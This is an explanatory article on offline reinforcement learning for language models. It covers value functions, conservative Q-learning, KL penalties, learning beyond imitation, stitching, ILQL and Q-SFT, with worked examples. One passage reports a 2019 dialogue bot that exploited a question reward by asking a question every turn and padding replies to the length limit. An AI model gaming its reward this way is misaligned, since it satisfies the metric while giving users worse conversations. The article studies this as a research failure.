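# Offline reinforcement learning for language models, and combining learning from data with reinforcement learning

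## What is offline reinforcement learning, and how does it apply to writing text?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must find the best way of acting it can using only a fixed dataset of past behaviour and its rewards, without trying new actions. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning.

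Offline reinforcement learning is most useful where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give medicine as an example, because letting a half-trained program try out treatments on patients would be unsafe, but records of past treatment exist. Conversation is another example. Practising on live customers is expensive, but a firm with human staff can record the conversations they already have.

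Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, get most of their abilities by learning to predict recorded human text, which makes them skilled imitators. Offline reinforcement learning might let them use the same kind of text to do better than the people who wrote it.

### Text as a series of decisions

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. It stops when it draws a special end-of-text token.

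Writing text fits the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, with little adjustment. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, so a language model is already a policy before any training with rewards. An episode is one complete reply, which researchers call a rollout when they sample it from the model during training. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set the reward to zero for every token except the last, whose reward is the score for the whole reply. That score may come from a check, such as whether the answer matches or a test passes (a verifiable reward), or from a reward model, a second model trained on human comparisons to score replies.

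Writing text is simpler than robotics in one respect, because adding a token to a text yields exactly one new text, while a robot arm that pushes a cup may send it to any of several places. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that all the randomness within a reply therefore comes from the policy. In a conversation, the other speaker's answers add randomness between replies.

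When a text of several hundred tokens gets a single score at the end, it isn't obvious which tokens contributed to that score. Value functions are used to estimate each token's contribution. V(s) is the expected future reward from state s if the current policy continues from there. Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and then following the same policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state.

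As an example, suppose a toy model writes three-token replies to a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The first token is "Update" with probability 0.4 or "Restart" with probability 0.6. After "Update" comes "firmware" with probability 0.75 or "password" with probability 0.25. The third token always ends the text. Only "Update firmware" solves the problem and earns a reward of 1; every other reply earns 0.

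We can compute the values by working backwards from the end of the reply. After "Update firmware", only the end token remains, and it brings the reward, so V = 1. After "Update", V = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75. After "Restart", V = 0. Before the first token, V = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3. So "Update" has a Q of 0.75 and an advantage of 0.45, while "Restart" has an advantage of −0.3. After "Update", "firmware" has an advantage of 0.25. The end token has an advantage of 0 because it has no alternative. Each token now has its own score, and adding the advantages along the successful reply to the starting value gives the reward, 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.

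The rule behind this calculation is the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If several states could follow, V(s′) is an average over them. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all work on language models sets γ to 1. When the only reward comes at the end, a lower γ would make a correct long answer worth less than a correct short one.

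That version of the equation evaluates the current policy. To look for the best policy, a method called Q-learning replaces V(s′) with the highest Q in s′. In the toy example, the Q of "Update" then rises from 0.75 to 1, because the best continuation is "firmware". There are too many possible texts to work backwards through them all, so a neural network estimates Q, and training moves each estimate towards the reward plus the network's own estimate for the next state. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it causes problems in offline learning.

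### Four ways to train on one log

Suppose the router company has a log of 20,000 support chats, each with a note on whether the customer's problem was solved. The simplest way to use the log is to train a model to imitate the staff. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this by raising the probability of each token the staff typed, however the chat ended, so the model learns their bad habits along with the good ones. Levine, in the blog post *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, objects that this kind of training doesn't reward success. A right answer becomes more probable than a wrong one only because people typed it more often.

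On-policy reinforcement learning uses little from the log except the opening questions. The current model writes its own replies, a real or simulated customer responds, and the outcome determines the reward. After one or a few updates, the company discards these chats and collects new ones. Classic off-policy reinforcement learning instead stores the old log together with chats from earlier model versions, and its updates draw on all of this data while the newest version adds more.

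Offline reinforcement learning trains the model only on the log, with no new chats until training has finished. Whatever produced the log, here the company's staff, is called the behaviour policy. Unlike imitation, the method uses the notes on outcomes to estimate which replies tend to lead to a solved problem, and makes those replies more likely. Levine argues that it could even combine the good parts of different employees' chats into one that no single employee managed, which researchers call stitching.

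Of these terms, "off-policy" has the least settled meaning. Levine and colleagues use it for learning from any other policy's actions, which makes offline learning an extreme case of off-policy learning. The line between off-policy and on-policy learning is also unclear. Yang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for language models as almost entirely on-policy. Han and Hu call the typical set-up off-policy, because the software that generates replies computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, and because some replies come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Both descriptions fit the same systems. But a model differs much less from its own slightly older copy than from a support desk, and offline learning has to cope with the larger difference.

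### The trouble with actions nobody took

If no employee ever suggested a firmware update, the log contains no evidence that it works. A subtler problem is distribution shift, the gap between the situations and actions in the data and those the trained model produces. To beat the staff, a model has to do something they did not do, and its estimates are least reliable for those actions.

Small errors also compound. Levine and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Ross and others for a very favorable case, in which the data give the correct action in every recorded state. If the learner errs at a rate ε in such states, the best upper bound on its mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. If the learner can collect correct answers for the states it actually reaches, the bound grows only with Hε. For an error rate of one in a thousand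 and 100 steps, those terms are 10 and 0.1.

Learning values is also difficult because Q-learning tends to select tokens whose values are overestimated. The network estimates Q for every token in the vocabulary, typically between 32,000 and 150,000 tokens, while a log usually holds just one continuation of any long stretch of text. The estimates for all the other tokens are guesses, some too high and some too low. These errors would do little harm if they averaged out, but Q-learning takes the maximum. Suppose the recorded token is truly worth 0.6 and the unrecorded ones about 0.1, with their estimates scattered widely around 0.1. Among so many, an unrecorded token may well be estimated at 0.9, and the maximum selects it because its error is so large. Bootstrapping then copies the 0.9 into the training target for the previous token, and from there back through the text.

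In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program tends to correct such an error by trying the overrated action, earning a poor reward, and lowering its estimate. A program learning from a fixed log can't do this because it can't try the action. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) demonstrated the problem with a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two learners ran the same algorithm on the same data, and the only difference was that one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, a learner was given a million steps recorded from an expert. It soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

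More data may not help. In an experiment that Levine and colleagues reproduce, another simulated robot's performance rose and then fell sharply as training went on, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall. These are small control problems with continuous movements, so we can infer little about text from the size of the effect. The mechanism is general, though. Yang and colleagues suspect that the large number of possible actions, sparse rewards and long episodes help explain why language-model training has mostly stayed on-policy.

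### Staying close, or assuming the worst

One standard remedy is to choose only actions similar to those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a second network to propose such actions, then picked the proposal with the highest estimated value. They proved that a simple version of this method does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof covers problems that are small enough to tabulate and have no randomness in what follows an action.

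The drawback is that a model kept close to the behaviour of mediocre staff stays mediocre, though much depends on how "close" is defined. Levine and colleagues consider data from a policy that acts entirely at random. Such data cover every action, so learning from them should be easy. Yet a rule that keeps the new policy's probabilities near the old ones would force it to go on acting largely at random. A rule that only excludes actions the behaviour policy hardly ever takes would be enough, and would leave the model free to choose among the rest.

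The other remedy is to make value estimates deliberately pessimistic. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces a training term that lowers the values of actions the current policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. These effects roughly cancel for recorded actions, so the term mainly lowers overestimated values for unrecorded ones. If the term is weighted heavily enough, the estimated value of the policy as a whole provably stays below its true value, although estimates for single actions may still be too high. ILQL, an offline method that learns values for a language model's tokens, applies this conservatism to text.

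In 2020, Kumar and colleagues reported returns two to five times those of earlier methods on many simulated tasks. On several datasets recorded from people, their method was the only one tested that beat plain imitation. These results favor pessimism, but they also show how poorly the other offline methods they tested learned from human data.

### Putting a price on change

For language models, the usual way of staying close is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for a fixed reference model. The divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over replies y drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two agree. Training then maximises

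expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of moving. In classic offline learning the reference is the behaviour policy; with language models it is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began.

The problem has an exact solution. It is easiest to state with the entire reply as a single action, a framing that *From r to Q* (2024) sets beside the token-by-token one:

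π₁(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π₁). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π₁ and negative otherwise, so π₁ is the best policy. Levine and colleagues give the same formula for single actions, with Q in place of the reward. Nobody can sum over all possible replies to compute Z, so in practice training only approximates the solution.

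Suppose the reference model answers the router question with either an apology (probability 0.8, reward 0) or the right fix (probability 0.2, reward 1). Let β be 0.5. The apology gets a weight of 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 and the fix a weight of 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.28, gives the apology a probability of about 0.35 and the fix about 0.65.

So the ideal policy under this objective still apologises about a third of the time. Always giving the fix would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × log 5 ≈ 0.80, for a net score of about 0.20, whereas the mixture scores 0.41. With β = 0.1, the fix gets more than 99.9 per cent of the probability. With β = 5, its probability rises only from 0.20 to 0.23.

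The formula also shows how the penalty limits the effect of errors in the scores. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, no reply's probability can grow by more than a factor of e², about 7.4, so a reply that the reference model gives once in a million tries stays rare even if its score is badly wrong. This protection depends on the scores staying in range, and a value estimate that has diverged will outweigh the penalty. Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, it limits good replies too, and a reply with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The same limit applies to DPO, which starts from this formula and trains on pairs of better and worse replies.

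A language model gives almost any reply some tiny probability, so in practice it matters whether a good one turns up in a reasonable number of tries. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The reference model in the router example finds the fix one time in five, so its pass@10 is about 0.89.

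## How could a model do better than the people it learned from?

In December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT appeared, Levine argued that the most useful abilities of language models might still be untapped. In his view, a language model is a model of people, because it predicts which keys they will press at a computer. Its training puts as much weight on making an answer look human as on making it correct. Reinforcement learning would add the missing goal, which the system could pursue using the language model's knowledge of how people behave.

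One of Levine's examples is a tutoring program whose reward is the pupil's mark in an exam after the lesson. Trial and error would also be impractical here, and it would have to be repeated for every new task, so Levine proposes learning from records of human teachers.

The main example is a tech-support desk with two experts. One is friendly and can calm an angry customer but then gives the wrong answer, while the other understands display drivers but has less charm. Neither can help an angry customer with a difficult driver problem, but a model that stitched their chats together could in principle.

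A model might do better than the people it learned from by averaging out their errors, by copying each of them only at their best, or by joining parts of different episodes. *Generative AI Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach and Zhang, 2025) compares today's generative models to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside, and concludes that imitation can only get "as good as the best humans". That limit is slightly too strict, because averaging out errors needs no rewards and so is possible with imitation alone.

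### Averaging out individual errors

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each learned to predict the next character of the game record, without being given a board or the rules. The researchers then rated the models by having them play the chess program Stockfish at three strength levels.

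The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely moves. At temperature 1 the model draws moves with the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, although the paper elsewhere puts the weaker one at about 1450. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it learned from.

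Lowering the temperature can make an imitator better than the players it learned from if their mistakes differ. Suppose that in a toy position each player finds the right move with probability 0.4 and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each with probability 0.1. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 is also right 40 per cent of the time. The usual way to apply a temperature τ is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale. At τ = 0.5 the right move gets 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73 per cent, and near 0 it gets almost 100 per cent. This works because a lower temperature favours the most common move, which here is the right one. If the players instead share one misconception, so that a single wrong move has probability 0.6, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the chance of the right move from 40 to 31 per cent.

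Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting where every expert faces the same situations equally often, a model needs a low temperature to outperform the best expert it imitates. At temperature 1, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's reward.

In real games, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning for the model trained on the weakest players by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose mostly because of occasional blunders, and that different players make different blunders.

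The players' errors therefore have to be diverse. To explain why the 1500 model failed, the researchers measured how varied the recorded moves were in positions that came up often, and found the least variety in the data with the highest rating limit. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three datasets, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game because nearly every position there is unique.

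In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the diversity condition more directly with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each had about 20 per cent of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

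So a model trained by imitation can outperform every individual it imitates. It still can't favor a move that most of them would reject, and Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence of solutions beyond a human expert.

### Copying people at their best

Real people often share misconceptions, so voting isn't enough. It helps if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 10 per cent of questions on cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each scores 50 per cent on an exam split evenly between the subjects. If they write equal amounts about each subject, a model that imitates them at temperature 1 also scores 50 per cent. If each instead writes 80 per cent of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent.

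Abreu and colleagues found the same effect in their simulation. With enough experts, a model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their own areas.

If a support desk doesn't sort its customers this way, the model needs the notes on outcomes. Levine's simplest suggestion is to imitate only the most successful chats, which amounts to copying the friendly expert with angry customers and the technical one with hard problems. This approach, called filtered fine-tuning, can't teach the model to handle a whole conversation better than anyone in the data did.

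Outcomes can also help to score the individual choices within an episode, but a plain average of outcomes may mislead. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, the paper that introduced ILQL, give an example in which the aim is to write the most positive film review possible. In their imagined data:

| Opening | What follows | Share of data | Reward |
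|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was" | mild praise | 45% | +0.5 |
| "The movie wasn't" | complaints | 45% | −1 |
| "The movie wasn't" | a turn to extravagant praise | 10% | +1 |

The average reward after "wasn't" is (0.45 × (−1) + 0.10 × 1) / 0.55, or about −0.64. (The paper's figure shows −6.4, apparently a typo.) A method that estimates these averages once and then picks the best opening will choose "was" and get a reward of 0.5.

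Repeating the improvement does better. After "The movie wasn't good", praise is worth +1 and complaints −1, so the improved policy goes on to praise the film. Recalculated for this policy, the value of "wasn't" is +1, which is higher than 0.5. The earlier estimate of −0.64 was correct for how people in the data continued, but the model can continue differently. Q-learning makes this improvement in every update.

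Snell and colleagues also built a dataset with this structure for the word-guessing game Wordle. ILQL learned to give the higher value to the branch with the best ending, while a method that improved only once preferred the safer branch. The researchers designed the data to produce this difference and acknowledge that real language tasks may not have the same structure.

### Joining parts of different episodes

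In the film example, copying the best tenth of the reviews would work just as well, because the ideal review is already there in full. Levine's support desk is harder. Suppose the log contains three sorts of chat about display drivers:

- An angry customer reaches the friendly expert, who asks about their day. The customer calms down, but the expert suggests the wrong fix. The reward is 0.
- An angry customer reaches the technical expert, who goes straight to the driver settings. The customer gives up. The reward is 0.
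- A calm customer reaches the technical expert and follows the same instructions to the end. The reward is 1.

No chat that began with an angry customer succeeded, so imitating the successful chats can't teach a model how to open such a conversation, and averaging outcomes gives both openings a value of 0. Under the Bellman equation, giving a calm customer the driver instructions is worth 1, so having a calm customer is worth 1. Asking an angry customer about their day calms them, so that question is worth 1 too. The resulting policy asks about the customer's day and then gives the driver instructions, a sequence that appears in no logged chat. This is called stitching, and it lets a method learn from failed episodes as well as successful ones.

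Not every method that uses rewards can do better than the people it learned from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Decision Transformer, which learns to imitate recorded sequences given their total reward and is then prompted with a high total. Because it imitates recorded sequences, it can't reliably produce a combination that none of them contains.

Stitching works only where episodes pass through the same or similar states. Two recorded paths through a maze may cross at the same square, but two support chats almost never match word for word, so the network has to treat the calm customers in both chats as if they were in nearly the same situation. Levine expects pretraining to make this possible, since a customer's mood helps to predict what they will type. But much of the relevant state is hidden in the speakers' minds. Levine also leaves open how much data the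 method would need, and some tasks may have only a handful of complete conversations.

The model may also join parts of different chats that don't fit together. For example, a customer who has just calmed down may lose patience sooner than one who was calm from the start. If no chat in the log combines small talk with the right fix, the model can't learn this difference from the log.

Evidence from outside language suggests that a model trained offline can do much better than every example in its data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained a scheduling program on solutions made by random choices. The best solutions in the data had an average gap (how far they fell short of a good schedule) of 28.16 per cent. The trained program's average gap was 10.68 per cent in a single attempt.

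Random data can be useful because a random attempt is much more likely to get some parts right than to get everything right. If a schedule takes 20 decisions with five options each, a random attempt gets all of them right about once in 95 trillion tries, but gets any given decision right one time in five. The result is consistent with stitching, but doesn't distinguish it from other kinds of generalisation. Scheduling is also an easier setting than conversation, because the program can compute exactly how good each schedule is.

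### What the data must already contain

All three ways of outperforming the data depend on good material already in it. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, copying the best only if someone did well, and stitching only if each useful step appears in some episode. Coverage is the formal version of this requirement in the theory of offline learning.

In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) measure how well the data cover the best policy with a number, C\*. It is the largest ratio, across all pairs of state and action, of how often the best policy would visit a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. C\* is 1 if the data come from the best policy, and infinite if the best policy needs a step that the data never show.

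For tasks where an episode earns at most 1, they bound the reward lost relative to the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

imitation: (C\* − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C\* · S · H/N) + C\* · S · H/N

H is the effective length of an episode, S is the number of states and N is the number of recorded steps. As the data grow, the terms containing N shrink towards zero. Offline reinforcement learning can then approach the best policy, but the bound for imitation keeps its first term. With H = 50 and C\* = 1.02, that term is 0.5, which is half the maximum total reward for an episode.

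These are worst-case guarantees for problems with a countable list of states, so we can learn little from them about the size of the gain for a language model, but they do show when to expect one. Kumar and colleagues prove that when C\* = 1, no offline method can improve much on imitation without some further structure in the task. On long tasks, however, offline reinforcement learning can beat imitation of an expert if it learns from sufficiently noisy data, which contain evidence about what follows a mistake.

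For language models, coverage concerns the probability of whole replies. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) start with a source of good replies and measure the share of its replies that the model is at least N times less likely to give than the source is. If the source gives a certain reply half the time and the model gives it once in 1,000 tries, the model is 500 times less likely to give it, so the reply counts as missing for N = 100 but not for N = 1,000. They prove that a small missing share is necessary and sufficient for success at best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward.

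For reinforcement learning, they make a weaker claim, that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Their theory also suggests that a model trained to predict the next token tends to get its coverage from the training text, so success is unlikely on a task for which that text contains almost no good examples.

A model can't learn an action that nobody tried unless it generalises to it or explores. Generalisation works to some extent. In another experiment, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that no single expert could answer, because each required two facts known to different experts. The trained model got 34 per cent right, and more than 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple guessing rule got 20 per cent. However, both facts were in the training data, and the researchers say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

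Exploration needs fresh interaction, and even then the results depend on coverage, meaning which outputs the model already has a reasonable chance of producing. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used on-policy reinforcement learning to make models produce a film quotation, rewarding only the complete line. One model produced it 3.5 per cent of the time before this training and 99.9 per cent afterwards. When the researchers first trained the same model away from the quotation, so that it never appeared in 10,000 samples, reinforcement learning left the rate at zero.

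Partial credit can guide a model towards solutions it rarely produces. On one competition mathematics problem, a model that initially answered correctly 3.9 per cent of the time reached only 10.2 per cent when rewarded for the final answer alone. With credit for each of five intermediate results, it reached 92.2 per cent, and some of its solutions combined steps in new ways. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows. But this model could already solve the problem occasionally, and whoever wrote the scoring scheme had to know the steps of the solution. A version of the model trained away from the correct answer learned to earn more partial credit, but still solved the problem in none of 128 attempts.

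## How can a value be learned for every token?

Most tasks have no partial-credit scheme like the one for the competition problem, so a network called a critic has to learn the value of each token from the outcomes of whole attempts.

### Early critics for dialogue

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 exchanges with people. They then computed rewards from people's reactions, such as cheerful words, long conversations or laughter (counted as the number of "ha"s), and added a reward for asking questions. The bots chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000.

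Plain Q-learning on these exchanges produced a bot that asked a question in every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". The reward for questions was easy to exploit, and Q-learning overestimated the value of words that the data hardly covered. In the best-rated version, adding a KL penalty towards a pretrained language model raised fluency from 2.4 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but overall quality only from 1.9 to 2.3. The trained bots drew more of the rewarded reactions than the pretrained model, but people did not rate their quality any higher.

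This method needs the pretrained model's probabilities throughout training, which Snell and colleagues describe as an additional source of compounding error. When they adapted the method to transformers, training was highly unstable, and the model often ended up producing incomprehensible text.

*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids gibberish by having the critic score whole replies. Its bot sells goods from Craigslist advertisements and gets a higher reward for a higher price. At each turn, a language model proposes five replies, and the critic scores each one with five possible prices, making 25 combinations. The language model is fine-tuned on human negotiations, so the critic never scores arbitrary strings of words.

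The drawback is the computation needed to generate the candidates. Q-learning needs the value of the best next reply, so training also needs candidates for every recorded turn. Verma and colleagues generated five for each turn in advance and reused them. When Snell and colleagues did the same for a larger dialogue dataset, this step alone took more than 30 hours on one graphics processor.

In *GPT-Critic* (2022), Jang, Lee and Kim start from the same difficulty, that very few of the astronomically many possible sentences make sense as a reply. Their model writes candidate replies, a critic guides the choice among them, and the model then learns to imitate the chosen ones. This keeps the language natural, but training again has to stop to generate text.

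### Learning values without trying every token

ILQL learns its values without generated replies or another model's probabilities. It adapts implicit Q-learning, a 2021 method for control problems, to text. The method estimates how good the better next tokens are among those that appear in the data, which avoids computing an error-prone maximum over all possible next tokens.

Two estimates train each other. The first is Q, which ILQL fits with an ordinary squared error:

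Q loss = (r(s, a) + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a))²

The second is V, which has a lopsided squared error. Write u for Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which V falls short of the recorded token's Q:

V loss = τ · u² if u is positive, and (1 − τ) · u² if u is negative

With τ = 0.5, underestimates and overestimates count equally, and V settles at the average Q of the recorded tokens. With a higher τ, underestimates are penalized more heavily than overestimates, so V moves up towards the highest Q among them. The value where V settles is called an expectile.

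Suppose that in some state a quarter of the recorded next tokens have a Q of 1 and the rest have a Q of 0. V settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

τ × 0.25 × (1 − V) = (1 − τ) × 0.75 × V

This gives V = 0.25 for τ = 0.5, which is the plain average. V rises to about 0.44 for τ = 0.7, 0.75 for τ = 0.9, and about 0.97 for τ = 0.99. Snell and colleagues used values of τ between 0.7 and 0.9 on most tasks. The higher V then enters the Q loss for the previous token, so a good continuation raises the value estimates of earlier tokens, as the film-review example requires.

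ILQL uses the lopsided error only for V, so its optimism applies only to the choice of token, which the model controls. The Q loss treats errors in both directions alike, so it averages over luck, such as a customer responding well to a bad reply. If ILQL applied the expectile to the outcomes themselves, a reckless reply that happened to work one time in four would look good.

A log rarely contains two continuations of the same conversation, so the expectile can favour the better choices only if the network treats similar conversations as nearly the same state. Stitching also requires this.

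### Turning values into text

The Q loss corrects only the recorded token's Q, so ILQL adds a third loss to deal with the guesses for all the others:

−α · log( exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′) )

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the loss used to train an ordinary language model, with Q-values in place of the usual scores, so it adds almost no computation. It raises the recorded token's Q-value relative to all the others, which amounts to conservative Q-learning's pessimism about unrecorded actions. The weight α is small enough that the loss does not dominate the learned values.

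To write text, ILQL combines the critic with a separate model π₀, which has learned to imitate the data by supervised fine-tuning. Each candidate token gets the score

log π₀(a | s) + w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))

and the program converts these scores back into probabilities. V(s) is the same for every candidate, so it drops out in the conversion and only differences in Q matter. The result has the same form as the ideal policy under a KL penalty, with w in the place of 1/β.

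Suppose the imitation model gives an apology a probability of 0.9 and a useful question a probability of 0.1, and the critic estimates their Q-values at 0.2 and 0.7. With w = 4, the weights are 0.9 × e^0.8 ≈ 2.00 and 0.1 × e^2.8 ≈ 1.64, so the question's probability rises to about 0.45. With w = 8, it rises to about 0.86.

Because w enters only at this last step, a developer can change it without retraining. Snell and colleagues also tried the more usual method, training a new policy on the data with extra weight on tokens with a high advantage. Its best score was slightly worse, and its results varied about six times as much when the training settings changed.

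### What ILQL gained

All of these experiments used GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a 2019 language model. The synthetic Wordle test, in which ILQL preferred the branch with the best ending, used a deliberately misleading dataset. A strong player supplied 9 per cent of the games. Another 45.5 per cent came from a player who made the same two excellent opening guesses and then wasted the remaining turns by repeating them. The rest came from a mediocre player. A good opening therefore usually led to a bad result. The test compared the critics' estimates and did not count how many games each method won.

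A second Wordle test, which did count guesses, used 214,930 games that people had posted on Twitter. The posts show only the coloured squares, so the researchers filled in words that fitted them. ILQL averaged 2.13 wrong guesses per game, compared with 2.61 for plain imitation, 2.23 for a method that improves on the data only once, and 1.75 for a hand-written strategy.

The most informative test used Visual Dialogue, a dataset in which one person asks questions about a picture that another person can see. The trained model asks the questions and a simulated partner answers. Under the standard reward, the model loses a point for each turn in which the picture is still hard to pick out from others. A second version also subtracts two points whenever the partner answers just "yes" or "no". A third extends this penalty to other uninformative answers, such as "I can't tell". Because people ask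 many yes-or-no questions, the same human dialogues that are good data under the standard reward are poor data under the other two.

| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Wider penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| One-step value learning | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

On the standard reward, filtered fine-tuning had the best average, though all four methods were close. The data were already nearly optimal for that reward, and Kumar and colleagues had proved that offline learning can't improve much on imitation in such a case. With the yes/no penalty, ILQL scored 5.28 points higher than plain fine-tuning, and one-step value learning scored 4.94 points higher. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a value estimate at all, and repeated improvement added a little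 more. The difference between ILQL and one-step value learning was larger under the wider penalty.

Of the earlier methods tested on the same task, CHAI, at its best settings, matched ILQL's score of −5.57. But CHAI's results depended more on the settings, and it took 12.1 seconds to produce a dialogue, compared with 5.1 for ILQL. The method of Jaques and colleagues scored −10.05, barely better than plain fine-tuning.

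The researchers trained models on 4 million Reddit comments, with a penalty of 5 points for a moderately toxic comment and 10 for a severely toxic one. ILQL and the one-step method both scored a perfect 0.0, against −0.74 for fine-tuning on only the non-toxic comments and −3.51 for fine-tuning on everything. A model trained without toxic comments has no evidence about what to avoid. To test this explanation, the researchers randomly relabelled the moderately toxic comments as either harmless or severe. Filtered fine-tuning fell to −1.61, because some toxic comments now passed the filter, while both value methods stayed at 0.0. A perfect score doesn't show that the comments are good, since a very bland comment also avoids the penalty, and raising w made the comments less varied and less interesting.

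ILQL trains with three networks: the imitation model, the critic, and a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies stable targets. Generating text uses only two of them. In these experiments, training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, which is manageable for GPT-2 small but a serious burden for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Storing values in the model's own probabilities

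In later evaluations, however, ILQL and similar Q-learning methods often did worse than plain fine-tuning. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) cite these results, including those from the LMRL-Gym benchmark, in *Q-SFT* and suspect two causes. The critic is trained to match targets that move as its own estimates change, and this seems to become less stable in large networks. It also needs a new output layer that starts from random weights, so it discards what the pretrained output layer has learned about which token is likely to come next.

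Q-SFT keeps the original output layer and makes its probabilities stand for values. In ordinary fine-tuning, the recorded token gets a weight of 1 in the training loss. In Q-SFT it gets a weight of b, its estimated value, and the remaining 1 − b is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary:

loss = −b · log p(a | s) − (1 − b)/(|A| − 1) · Σ log p(a′ | s)

Here |A| is the size of the vocabulary, and the sum covers every token except the recorded one. The method assumes that the total reward lies between 0 and 1, so b can serve as a weight.

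Suppose support staff choose a certain token 30 per cent of the time in some state, and its value is 0.5. Training drives its probability towards roughly 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. To get the value back, we divide by how often the staff chose the token: 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. Q-SFT uses an ordinary imitation model π₀ to estimate that frequency, and computes the target for the previous token as

b = r + γ · max p(a′ | s′) / π₀(a′ | s′)

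This is the Bellman equation again, written in probabilities. Hong and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, p(a | s) lies between π₀(a | s) times the token's true optimal value and that value itself. The guarantee doesn't cover tokens whose value is close to zero.

The estimate is therefore safe, but it can be very low for rare tokens. This affects what the model writes, because Q-SFT adds w · p(a | s) to the imitation model's log-probability without first dividing by π₀. If staff used a token 1 per cent of the time and its value is 0.9, its p is only about 0.009. A mediocre token with a value of 0.2 that they used half the time has a p of about 0.1, so it gets a larger boost. Q-SFT can thus give a rare good token a high value when computing targets, yet hardly favour it when generating text.

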